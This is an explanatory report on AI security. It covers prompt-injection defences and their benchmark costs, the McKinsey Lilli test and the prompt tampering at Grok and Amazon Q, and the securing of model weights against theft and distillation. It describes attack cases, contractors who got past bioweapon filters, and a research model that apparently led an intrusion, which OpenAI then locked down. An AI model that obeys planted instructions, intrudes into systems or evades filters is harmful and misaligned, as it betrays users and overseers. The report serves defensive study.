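Narisetty and colleagues describe a much older version of the rule, the Biba model. A program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level and may no longer authorise actions that need a higher level. Under either version, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email could not send a reply on its owner's authority, which is much of what people want an email assistant to do.

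### Who revised the comparison?

The security company ThreatDown published an article headed *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. The phrase "SQL injection of the future" is ThreatDown's own and does not appear in either of the two NCSC posts of 30 August 2023 that the article drew on.

In one of these posts, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C wrote that security staff generally understood SQL injection and were seeing it less often, whereas prompt injection might be inherent to language models. The post described a bank's chatbot that reads an instruction hidden in a payment reference and sends the customer's money to the attacker. It advised designing each system so that its owner could accept the worst thing the application had permission to do. The other post, Martin R's *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, doesn't mention SQL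 injection. It reports that no failsafe protection exists and suggests adding a rules-based system on top of the model to block damaging actions.

The NCSC therefore strengthened its existing position in 2025. It had already contrasted prompt injection with SQL injection, but now it called the comparison dangerous and suggested comparing prompt injection to the confused deputy problem instead.

Willison is a clearer example of someone changing their mind. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), Willison proposed the name and called SQL injection the obvious parallel. Willison hoped AI companies would let developers send instructions and data separately, as in a parameterised query, but didn't know whether this was feasible. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison admitted to having no idea how to stop the attack reliably, and quoted a security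 engineer's explanation that SQL injection is a syntax error programmers can correct, while language models have no formal syntax to get wrong. In April 2023, Willison added a note to the first post calling the hoped-for separation "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the models of the time.

Willison took seven months to give up the idea that prompt injection could be fixed the way SQL injection is, though he kept the name. More than two years later, David C was still meeting experienced staff who expected such a fix.

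### Separating instructions from data outside the model

Pant and colleagues exempt systems in which something outside the model decides which actions to allow. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build such systems. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Each design gives up some of the agent's freedom.

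| Design | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Most of the model's flexibility |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any untrusted text | Plans that depend on what the agent finds; the text can still alter the content of an action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Tasks that don't divide up this way; a document can still get itself misjudged |
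| Two models | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads the untrusted text | The second model's answer may still contain what an attacker wanted |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted text | The text can still alter the content of an action |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | It protects only against instructions in the request |

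Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, used the fifth design in CaMeL, a system they published in 2025. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to the boss. A second model, which has no tools, does the formatting. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, though it can still change the email's wording.

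None of this fully solves the CV problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend map-reduce or the two-model design for screening applicants. A model that reads one CV and returns a score can't email anybody or change another candidate's score. Hidden text can still raise the score of the applicant who wrote it, because the designs limit what a manipulated model can do but don't protect the score itself.

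### What the separation costs

Estimates of how much the CaMeL defense reduces an agent's performance vary widely. AgentDojo is a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, many with instructions planted in the material. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, running on OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of these tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

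Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran the same benchmark on 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and found a much higher cost. Their paper, *CapLite*, is named after their own system.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks (of 13,935) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 |
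| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 |

All the defences except CapLite rely on the agent's own model to write something that software then enforces. Progent's model writes the rules about what to allow, and bad rules let attacks through. CaMeL's model writes the program, and a bad program usually fails to run. With one of the models, this happened in 68% of trials. CapLite takes its rules from the tool descriptions. Before it reads untrusted text, it decides on every action that changes something, and it carries out each one only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target. Otherwise, CapLite has to ask the user, which the test counted as a failure.

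CapLite's perfect score follows largely from this design, since an attack that needs an extra action can't succeed. Xu and colleagues excluded 20 cases per model, or 300 in all, in which the attacker only wanted the agent's answer to include a certain sentence, a kind of attack CapLite does not prevent. They found no significant link across the 15 models between capability and failures in writing rules or programs, although within the Gemma-4 family the share of trials in which CaMeL had no working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as model size increased.

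Cruder restrictions can reduce usefulness even more. In *CounterSteer* (2026), a filter that limited the agent's tools stopped all 176 attacks but left the agent with only 10.9% of its normal usefulness. Restrictions can also reduce usefulness without improving security. In *INFUSE* (2026), neither of the adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent clearly reduced successful attacks on agents that type commands into a computer's shell, and Progent cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models with reported figures. The result applies only to these adaptations, but it fits a warning from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that an attacker can combine harmless-looking commands to do harm. The only added defence that helped was a specially trained model, Meta-SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had broken in 96% of attempts.

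Much therefore depends on who writes the rules and how well. *Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto et al., 2026) enforces a policy while the model is still composing its output. It uses models that repeatedly revise a whole draft instead of writing from left to right. No attack succeeded when the policy was accurate, but a person or a system still has to produce an accurate policy for each task.

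Most of these results also come from fixed sets of attacks, which had made the twelve earlier defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues tried an attack tailored to Progent on one small model. Progent had cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the tailored attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. That is encouraging, but they tried only one handwritten attack and did not test a stronger, automatically optimised one.

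### What web security staff can reuse

Web security staff are right that prompt injection, like SQL injection, comes from mixing instructions with data, and that a structural barrier is better than a filter. Against SQL injection, the barrier goes where text enters the database, and the text can then do no harm. With a language model, the barrier has to go later, where the model's output turns into an action, and by then the model may already be following the attacker's instructions.

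Older habits of limiting privileges and checking every action are useful against prompt injection. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 relies heavily on them. The NCSC advises organisations not to depend only on a model's built-in safeguards, to run higher-risk agents in isolated environments and to give each agent only the credentials its task requires. Monitoring also remains useful, since David C expects attackers to need several tries and recommends watching for failed tool calls.

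Teams cannot expect a complete fix for prompt injection as they can for SQL injection, and a competency trap could form here. A filter is easy to add, does not restrict the agent's work and may stop nearly every attack in a standard test. An agent redesigned to limit what a manipulated model can do completes fewer tasks from the first day, and the team has to learn which actions to allow. A team that compares the two over a few weeks could reasonably keep the filter, and would then get no practice at setting those limits.

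## Should prompts be protected as critical assets?

A prompt injection fails if the model ignores it. An attacker who can edit the system prompt has an easier job, because developers train models to follow it. Many system prompts therefore deserve strong protection against alteration, though few need to be secret. A 2026 security test of an assistant at the consulting firm McKinsey showed the difference clearly.

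### The test of McKinsey's assistant

Lilli is McKinsey's internal chatbot. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the firm built it for more than 43,000 employees, who send it over 500,000 questions a month. CodeWall is a startup that sells automated security testing. Its founder, Paul Price, is its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall's agent began probing Lilli without a password or inside knowledge.

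The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests, and 22 of them required no authentication. One of the 22 stored users' searches in a database. The software handled the search terms with parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, but pasted field names straight into the query. Michael D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, points out that parameters protect values but don't protect table or column names in the same way. Lilli's error messages repeated the field names, and CodeWall says the agent needed fifteen attempts to work out the query from these messages and start receiving live data.

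CodeWall says the agent gained read and write access to the whole production database within two hours. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages stored as plain text, 57,000 user accounts and 95 configurations of prompts and models. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, which determined how it answered, which sources it cited and what it refused to do. The agent did not change the prompts, but CodeWall argues that an attacker could have done so with a single database command, without releasing new software. The altered prompts could have skewed financial advice, removed refusals or made Lilli include confidential details in text that consultants send to clients. A change to a prompt used in every conversation would affect nearly 17,000 answers a day.

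CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March and says McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised third party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

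The statement does not mention prompts, so it leaves open whether anyone had altered Lilli's instructions before CodeWall arrived. Jon Iwry's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (Wharton, 2026) recommends that organisations ask after an incident whether anyone altered the model's instructions and whether they need to recheck its output.

### What rests on CodeWall's word

CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the test sound impressive, and most of the details come only from its own account.

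| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Lilli had a vulnerability, which McKinsey fixed within hours | CodeWall and McKinsey |
| 22 open endpoints, 46.5 million messages, 95 configurations | CodeWall alone |
| Scanners missed the flaw for over two years | CodeWall alone |
| An attacker could have rewritten the prompts | CodeWall alone, though outside analysts find it plausible |
| No sign that anyone unauthorised accessed client data | McKinsey alone, citing a forensics firm it does not name |

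The security analyst Edward Kiledjian distinguishes what the agent could have reached from what it read and what it copied in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026). CodeWall's post does not make these distinctions clearly, so its totals may count database rows that the agent never opened. This would explain how 46.5 million messages could have been exposed even though McKinsey found no sign of access to client data. The same confusion affects CodeWall's figure of 728,000 files. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the agent had reached only the file names, and that the files themselves were stored elsewhere and "never at risk". Iwry still says the agent gained access to 728,000 confidential files.

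CodeWall's claim that an attacker could rewrite prompts needs the most care. An endpoint that stores searches must be able to write to the database. To change a prompt through it, an attacker would also need the database to accept an additional command, and the endpoint's account would need permission to write where the prompts were stored. Outsiders cannot check either condition because CodeWall did not publish the commands its agent used. The lack of a demonstration does not count against CodeWall, since a responsible tester would not have altered a live prompt.

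Price told the technology news site The Stack that outside penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, had also missed the flaw, as had ZAP, a widely used free scanner. Kiledjian finds this believable because most testing tools test malicious values and ignore field names. So two years of clean scans were good evidence only about the flaws the scanners looked for. Price also said that McKinsey had proofread and amended CodeWall's post before publication. If so, gross errors are less likely, but McKinsey did not necessarily confirm each figure.

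### Does a changed prompt leave a trace?

CodeWall says that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Some news reports repeated the idea, including The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, which said that nobody would have noticed. Kiledjian calls the claim too absolute because detection depends on how an organisation has set up its database logging, version history and monitoring.

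An administrator can turn on a database's audit logging, which records each command and the account that issued it. A developer can add a trigger, a small program that copies the old text, the new text and the time into a separate table whenever somebody edits a prompt. The web server may also keep the request that carried the command. CodeWall is right that tools watching for altered files or unusual programs would miss such an edit, because the database would be working normally. But neither CodeWall nor McKinsey has said what Lilli's database recorded.

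A log of prompt changes does not help much if nobody reads it or if an intruder can erase it. An attacker with full write access to a database may be able to delete a history table kept there, so the log should go to a system that the database account can't change. The log is also more useful if it records who made each edit. When every edit goes through one shared application account, the log shows only that the application changed a prompt.

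The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published thirteen months before the Lilli test, already recommended keeping an audit log of changes to system prompts. The code is voluntary. Within it, the log is a recommendation ("should"), while a more general audit trail covering how developers manage models, datasets and prompts is a requirement ("shall").

### Secrecy and integrity

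OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. Even attackers who never see the wording can work out most of its restrictions by asking questions and watching the answers.

OWASP argues that when a leaked prompt does cause harm, the underlying mistake is something other than the leak. In one of its examples, the prompt contains a password for a tool, which should never have been there. In another, the prompt for a bank's chatbot states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If a customer who learns the limit can get around it, the bank has relied on the model to enforce a rule that ordinary software should enforce.

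This advice is sound, but a team could wrongly conclude from it that a prompt is unimportant if it isn't secret and a leak would do little harm. OWASP's entry is about leakage and doesn't cover who may edit the stored text.

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) gives the example of a power plant whose sensor readings need no confidentiality but need high integrity, because false readings could disrupt the electricity supply. System prompts can have a similar profile. Under the standard, a system's rating for each property is the highest rating of any information it holds. A database like Lilli's might be rated as follows, using invented ratings.

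| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| System prompts | Low | High | Moderate |
| Database holding both | High | High | Moderate |

Storing the prompts alongside the messages raises the database's integrity rating from moderate to high. A team that considers only confidentiality would rate the prompts low and see no reason to change anything, since the messages already make the database highly confidential. The team might encrypt the messages and watch for large downloads, but neither measure would stop someone from editing a prompt.

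### Grok's altered instructions

Somebody altered the prompts of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, though nobody is known to have altered Lilli's. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users who asked about unrelated matters received comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, but did not say who was responsible or give the exact wording.

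People noticed quickly because the replies were public and had nothing to do with the questions. If someone had changed Lilli's prompt to make Lilli slightly favour one kind of acquisition, each answer would still have looked normal to the consultant reading it.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The first of these gives up secrecy in order to protect integrity, because outsiders can spot a bad change only if they can read the prompt.

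Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. In a since-deleted post, xAI's Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," Babuschkin wrote, explaining that users should be able to see them. He was using "protect" to mean "keep secret", but a company can publish a prompt and still restrict editing to a few people.

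The remedies did not prevent another failure two months later. On 7 July, an update to other software caused Grok to receive old instructions alongside its current ones. One of the old instructions told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The update was live for 16 hours, according to xAI's statement as reposted on *Groks instructies*, and Grok produced antisemitic posts. Willison (2025), in *10 posts tagged "xai"*, noted that the instruction xAI blamed did not appear in its published prompt history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new version automatically when it went live.

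The cause of the July posts is less certain than xAI's explanation suggests. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed the published prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Willison at first suspected those lines, and quoted the programmer Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into such behaviour. If Bicking is right, the prompt had so much influence partly because the model had weak safeguards. Either way, reviewing the stored prompt was not enough, because Grok received text that was not in it.

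### An approved change that did harm

An authorised change can also go wrong, even after testing. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, to make the model less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

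Anthropic said it would now test every change to this prompt on each model separately and roll out riskier changes gradually. It also built a tool to make changes easier to review and audit. These measures resemble those security writers recommend against intruders, although Anthropic adopted them to maintain quality. A 3% drop on one test shows that a reviewer can't reliably predict a line's effects by reading it, though an attacker with the same access might do much more harm.

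### What the Amazon case adds

In July 2025, an attacker got instructions into a release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, which adds an AI assistant to the Visual Studio Code editor. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (AWS, 2025) explains that the attacker used an access token with wider permissions than it needed to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. The release process then included the code automatically.

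According to SC Media, the attacker called the addition a "wiper", a program that destroys data, and claimed to have made it defective on purpose as a warning. AWS said only that a syntax error had stopped it from running. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* calls the planted text an injected prompt and reports that the altered version was available for almost a week before Amazon acknowledged the problem.

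Amazon's repository kept a full version history, so the company already had the record that CodeWall says prompts usually lack. The history helped Amazon find and remove the change afterwards, but it did not stop the release. That would have required mandatory approval from someone other than the change's author. Beyond that, the case is mainly about an access token with too many permissions, and companies can learn little from it about how to classify prompts.

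### What reclassification involves

Classifying prompts as critical assets is useful only if it changes who can edit them and what happens when someone does.

| Control | In practice | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person decides what the prompt should say and answers for changes | The Grok change that an employee made without asking anyone |
| Version history | The company keeps every version, with its author and date, and can restore the last good one | Checking whether anyone had altered Lilli's prompts |
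| Review | A second person approves each change after tests on every model that will use it | Claude Code and Amazon Q |
| Separate write access | The account that handles users' requests can read prompts but not edit them | Lilli |
| Alarm | Software compares what the model actually receives with the approved text | Grok in July |

Separate write access would have protected Lilli more than any other measure. If the account behind the search function had not had permission to edit prompts, CodeWall's agent could still have read them all but could not have changed them.

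A stronger version of the alarm uses a digital signature. When reviewers approved a prompt, the release system would use a secret key to compute a signature from the text, and Lilli would check that signature each time it loaded the prompt. An intruder who edits the text in the database can't produce a matching signature without the key. If the signature doesn't match, Lilli can go back to the last approved version and alert the prompt's owner.

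Such an alarm should rarely go off by mistake if every legitimate change follows the same route. If staff keep editing live prompts by hand, it will go off several times a week, and analysts will learn to close it without looking. The signature does not protect against a reviewer who approves a bad change, and it would not have detected Grok's old instructions in July if other software had added them after the check.

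Other text besides prompts also shapes an answer. D'Angelo includes the rules that decide which model handles a question and which documents it retrieves. CodeWall says it also found 3.68 million passages from McKinsey's research that Lilli could search. An attacker who altered a few of those passages could mislead consultants on a particular subject without changing any system prompt. If only the prompts were protected, the attacker would move to the next easiest target.

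### Are prompts just ordinary configuration?

D'Angelo, whose company Promptfoo makes testing tools for AI applications, argues that the Lilli case was a conventional software failure. Lilli had public documentation, missing authentication and an unsafe database query, all of which a competent web security team knows how to fix. If McKinsey had fixed them, nobody could have reached the prompts this way. On this view, much of what people call AI security is software security and "configuration governance", and prompts need the same change control as any other important setting.

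Protecting prompts as critical assets has practical drawbacks. Teams change prompts often, sometimes several times a week, and a slow approval process would delay both improvements and urgent fixes. Companies may also have hundreds of prompts that vary widely in importance, and if all of them are classed as critical, the label no longer helps anyone decide what to protect first. A new category can also draw attention away from the basic flaws that let intruders in.

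Kiledjian agrees that Lilli's flaws were textbook ones and that calling the test an "AI platform hack" was good marketing. Kiledjian still advises companies to treat prompts as crown jewels, because one flaw in a shared database could silently change an AI system's behaviour at scale. Rajat Rai, a practitioner quoted by The Stack, goes further and says that traditional security frameworks have no category for this kind of risk. That is wrong, because FIPS 199 has called for agencies to rate integrity separately since 2004, and a team only has to apply that category to prompts.

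The two sides recommend nearly the same controls, so they disagree mostly about whether companies already apply them. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) says that most companies treat prompts as ordinary configuration data and almost none monitor them for changes, but it cites no survey. Among the known cases, xAI and Anthropic both already had a process for checking prompt changes when their failures occurred. But if CodeWall is right, Lilli's prompts were database rows that anyone with write access could edit without a software release, so even good change control for code would not have protected them.

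The ordinary-configuration view is therefore right about the methods, but it assumes that companies already protect prompts as carefully as their other important settings. A sensible team would rank each prompt by the harm a hidden change could do. Enforcing permissions outside the model, as OWASP advises, reduces that harm for agents that take actions, because an altered prompt then can't authorise a payment that the payment software would refuse. It helps much less with an assistant like Lilli, whose main output is advice, because no permission check can detect a skewed recommendation. The prompts behind such an assistant belong in the highest category for integrity, while those for a tool that suggests meeting times can stay with the ordinary settings.

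## How did model weights become something to guard, and against what?

Developers have put secrecy first in protecting model weights, because anyone who copies the file has the whole model. This differs from most system prompts, where controlling who can edit the prompt matters more than keeping it secret. Developers came to this view of weights within a few years, and much of their security work now aims to prevent theft.

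### From shared files to secrets

In the 2010s, AI researchers often published a model's weights along with the paper describing it. Google did so in 2018 with BERT, a language model, so that others could build on it. But in 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse, and in 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as an online service. Weights had become a trade secret, because a company that sells access to a model loses its advantage if a competitor can run the same model.

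In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody soon posted them online. The US research organisation RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), citing LLaMA and a later leak at the French company Mistral. RAND argued that future models might matter to national security and that developers should therefore prepare for thieves who work for governments.

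In July 2023, before RAND's report, Anthropic discussed requiring a second person to approve access to model weights. That September, it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. RAND found that such policies named the attackers a company should withstand but did not yet set out concrete security measures. Its report was a turning point because it listed measures for each kind of attacker and gave companies and governments a common scale for security.

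### Why guard the weights and not the code?

One of RAND's two reasons for concentrating on weights is that they combine everything expensive about a model. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who steals the training code still has to gather the data and pay for the training, while a thief with the weights needs only computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

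The other reason is that weights are easier to protect. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many staff need to know it. The weights of a leading model can fill terabytes, and most people who use the model never need to read the file. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers the harder problem of protecting research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people and can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

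The decision to focus on guarding weights therefore partly reflects what security teams can protect well. That is a sensible way to choose a starting point, but it doesn't establish that most of the danger lies in the weights.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. With the experts' help, it estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker. It then defined a security level to match each class.

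| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | A few central copies, which staff can use only in ways that make copying hard |
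| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that can't output the weights |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. The levels address insider threats only from level 3 up, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2. RAND also said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. Even level 2 may have been hard for some developers. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

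The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels. On levels 4 and 5, some thought the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company that meets the level 4 benchmark has done what many experts recommend, but this is weaker evidence of security than having withstood the kind of attack that level is meant to stop.

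### How long would the file take to leave?

A very large file takes a long time to send over a slow connection, so a defender can gain time by limiting how fast data may leave. If a model has N weights, a thief copies b bits of each, and the limit is r bytes an hour, the transfer takes

T = Nb / 8r hours

Take a model with one trillion weights. At 16 bits each they fill 2 terabytes, but a thief could round each weight to 4 bits and still have a model that works fairly well. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume 4 bits, which gives 500 gigabytes. One of its examples for level 3 limits a server to 400 kilobytes an hour:

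500,000,000,000 / 400,000 = 1,250,000 hours, or about 143 years

RAND also warns that part of a model may be dangerous on its own, and suggests assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full model's size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full 500 GB | One tenth (50 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10-gigabit line | Under 7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 400 KB an hour | 143 years | 14 years |
| 1 GB a month, RAND's example of one researcher's quota | 42 years | 4 years |
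| 50 GB a month, or fifty such quotas | 10 months | 1 month |
| 5% of the weights a year, RAND's example for level 4 | 20 years | 2 years |

In RAND's example, fifty accounts might each receive a quota. Together, those quotas would let out 600 GB a year, more than the whole file, even though RAND suggests in the same passage that total output might stay below 1% of the weights a year. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker who took over their accounts would not need their cooperation. Total output therefore needs its own limit, even if each person has a quota.

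A percentage limit can also mislead if a team calculates it from the larger version of the weights. Five percent of the 2-terabyte version is 100 GB a year, and at that rate the whole 4-bit copy could leave in five years instead of twenty.

The limit also conflicts with selling the model. At five per cent of 500 GB, it allows 25 GB of output a year. An assistant as busy as McKinsey's Lilli, with 500,000 questions a month, would use 12 GB of that if an average answer took 2,000 bytes. A developer with thousands of such customers would have to run many separate sites, each with its own limit and its own copy of the weights to guard. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it very useful and compatible with normal work, and others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

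### Anthropic's measures of May 2025

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic explained that starting early let it develop and refine the measures before they became necessary. Practising early is one way to avoid a competency trap, since a team can be bad at a new procedure while less is at stake.

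The security side of ASL-3 has more than 100 controls. According to Anthropic's accompanying report, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make an undetected theft very difficult. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for Claude. Anthropic reported that setting the limits had an immediate benefit because it forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

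ASL-3 covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It leaves out states that target Anthropic specifically, as well as "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic distinguishes the two kinds of insider by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process weights, while a sophisticated one has access or can request it, so the standard excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights.

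Anthropic had narrowed the standard that same month. According to the change log published with its policy (Anthropic, 2026), the previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's level 3, by contrast, covers insiders and restricts what even authorised staff can copy, so a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting RAND's level 3. Anthropic did not promise to stop the employees it excluded, but it still had some protection against them because the rule requiring a second person's approval applies to them too.

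### Where developers stood in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and cites RAND's security level 4. However, the policy separates recommendations for the industry from Anthropic's own plans. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

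In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's (2026) account of that report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below RAND's level 3, which would be enough against most criminals but not against skilled hackers working for a government. The sources are anonymous, but the rating fits the goals of ASL-3. It also means that two and a half years after RAND told developers to prepare for state attackers, two leading developers had probably not reached the level designed to stop them.

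*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn RAND's level 5, the highest, into requirements for data centres that developers could still use productively.

### Copying a model without taking the file

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, by sending the model a huge number of questions and training on the answers.

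Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. They reached Claude through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

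Limits on outgoing data are little help here. If answers averaged 4,000 bytes, all 16 million would total 64 GB, about an eighth of the 500 GB file, and they would leave as ordinary replies to customers. Anthropic says that a single request can look harmless, but that patterns such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts reveal a campaign. It has built software to detect these patterns, tightened checks on some kinds of account and begun sharing information with other developers. This work requires quite different skills from securing a file.

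US agencies later accused six China-based firms of distillation attacks on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The next month, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move reasoning traces, the record of a model's intermediate steps, from one model to another. Such traces could make distillation cheaper.

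It is less clear how much the accused companies gained. Anthropic says their progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but it doesn't measure this in its post, and it uses the claim to support export controls that it already favoured. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places the accusations in a long dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Weight security is still worthwhile, because a distilled model is an imitation, whereas stolen weights are an exact copy. But a developer can lose much of its advantage through distillation even if nobody steals its weights.

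People can also misuse a model without copying its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, so a team that tracked only weight theft would have recorded no failure.

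### OpenAI's lock-down of checkpoints

In July 2026, OpenAI locked away a family of its own research models because one of them had led the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It moved the family's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

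These are familiar measures against theft, but here OpenAI used them to control who inside the company could run the models. Experience in guarding weights helps with this, because a company can withdraw a model only if it knows where every copy is. OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family on 29 July, six days after the main lockdown. RAND recommends keeping a complete list of copies to protect against theft, and the same list would help a safety team that needs to stop a model quickly.

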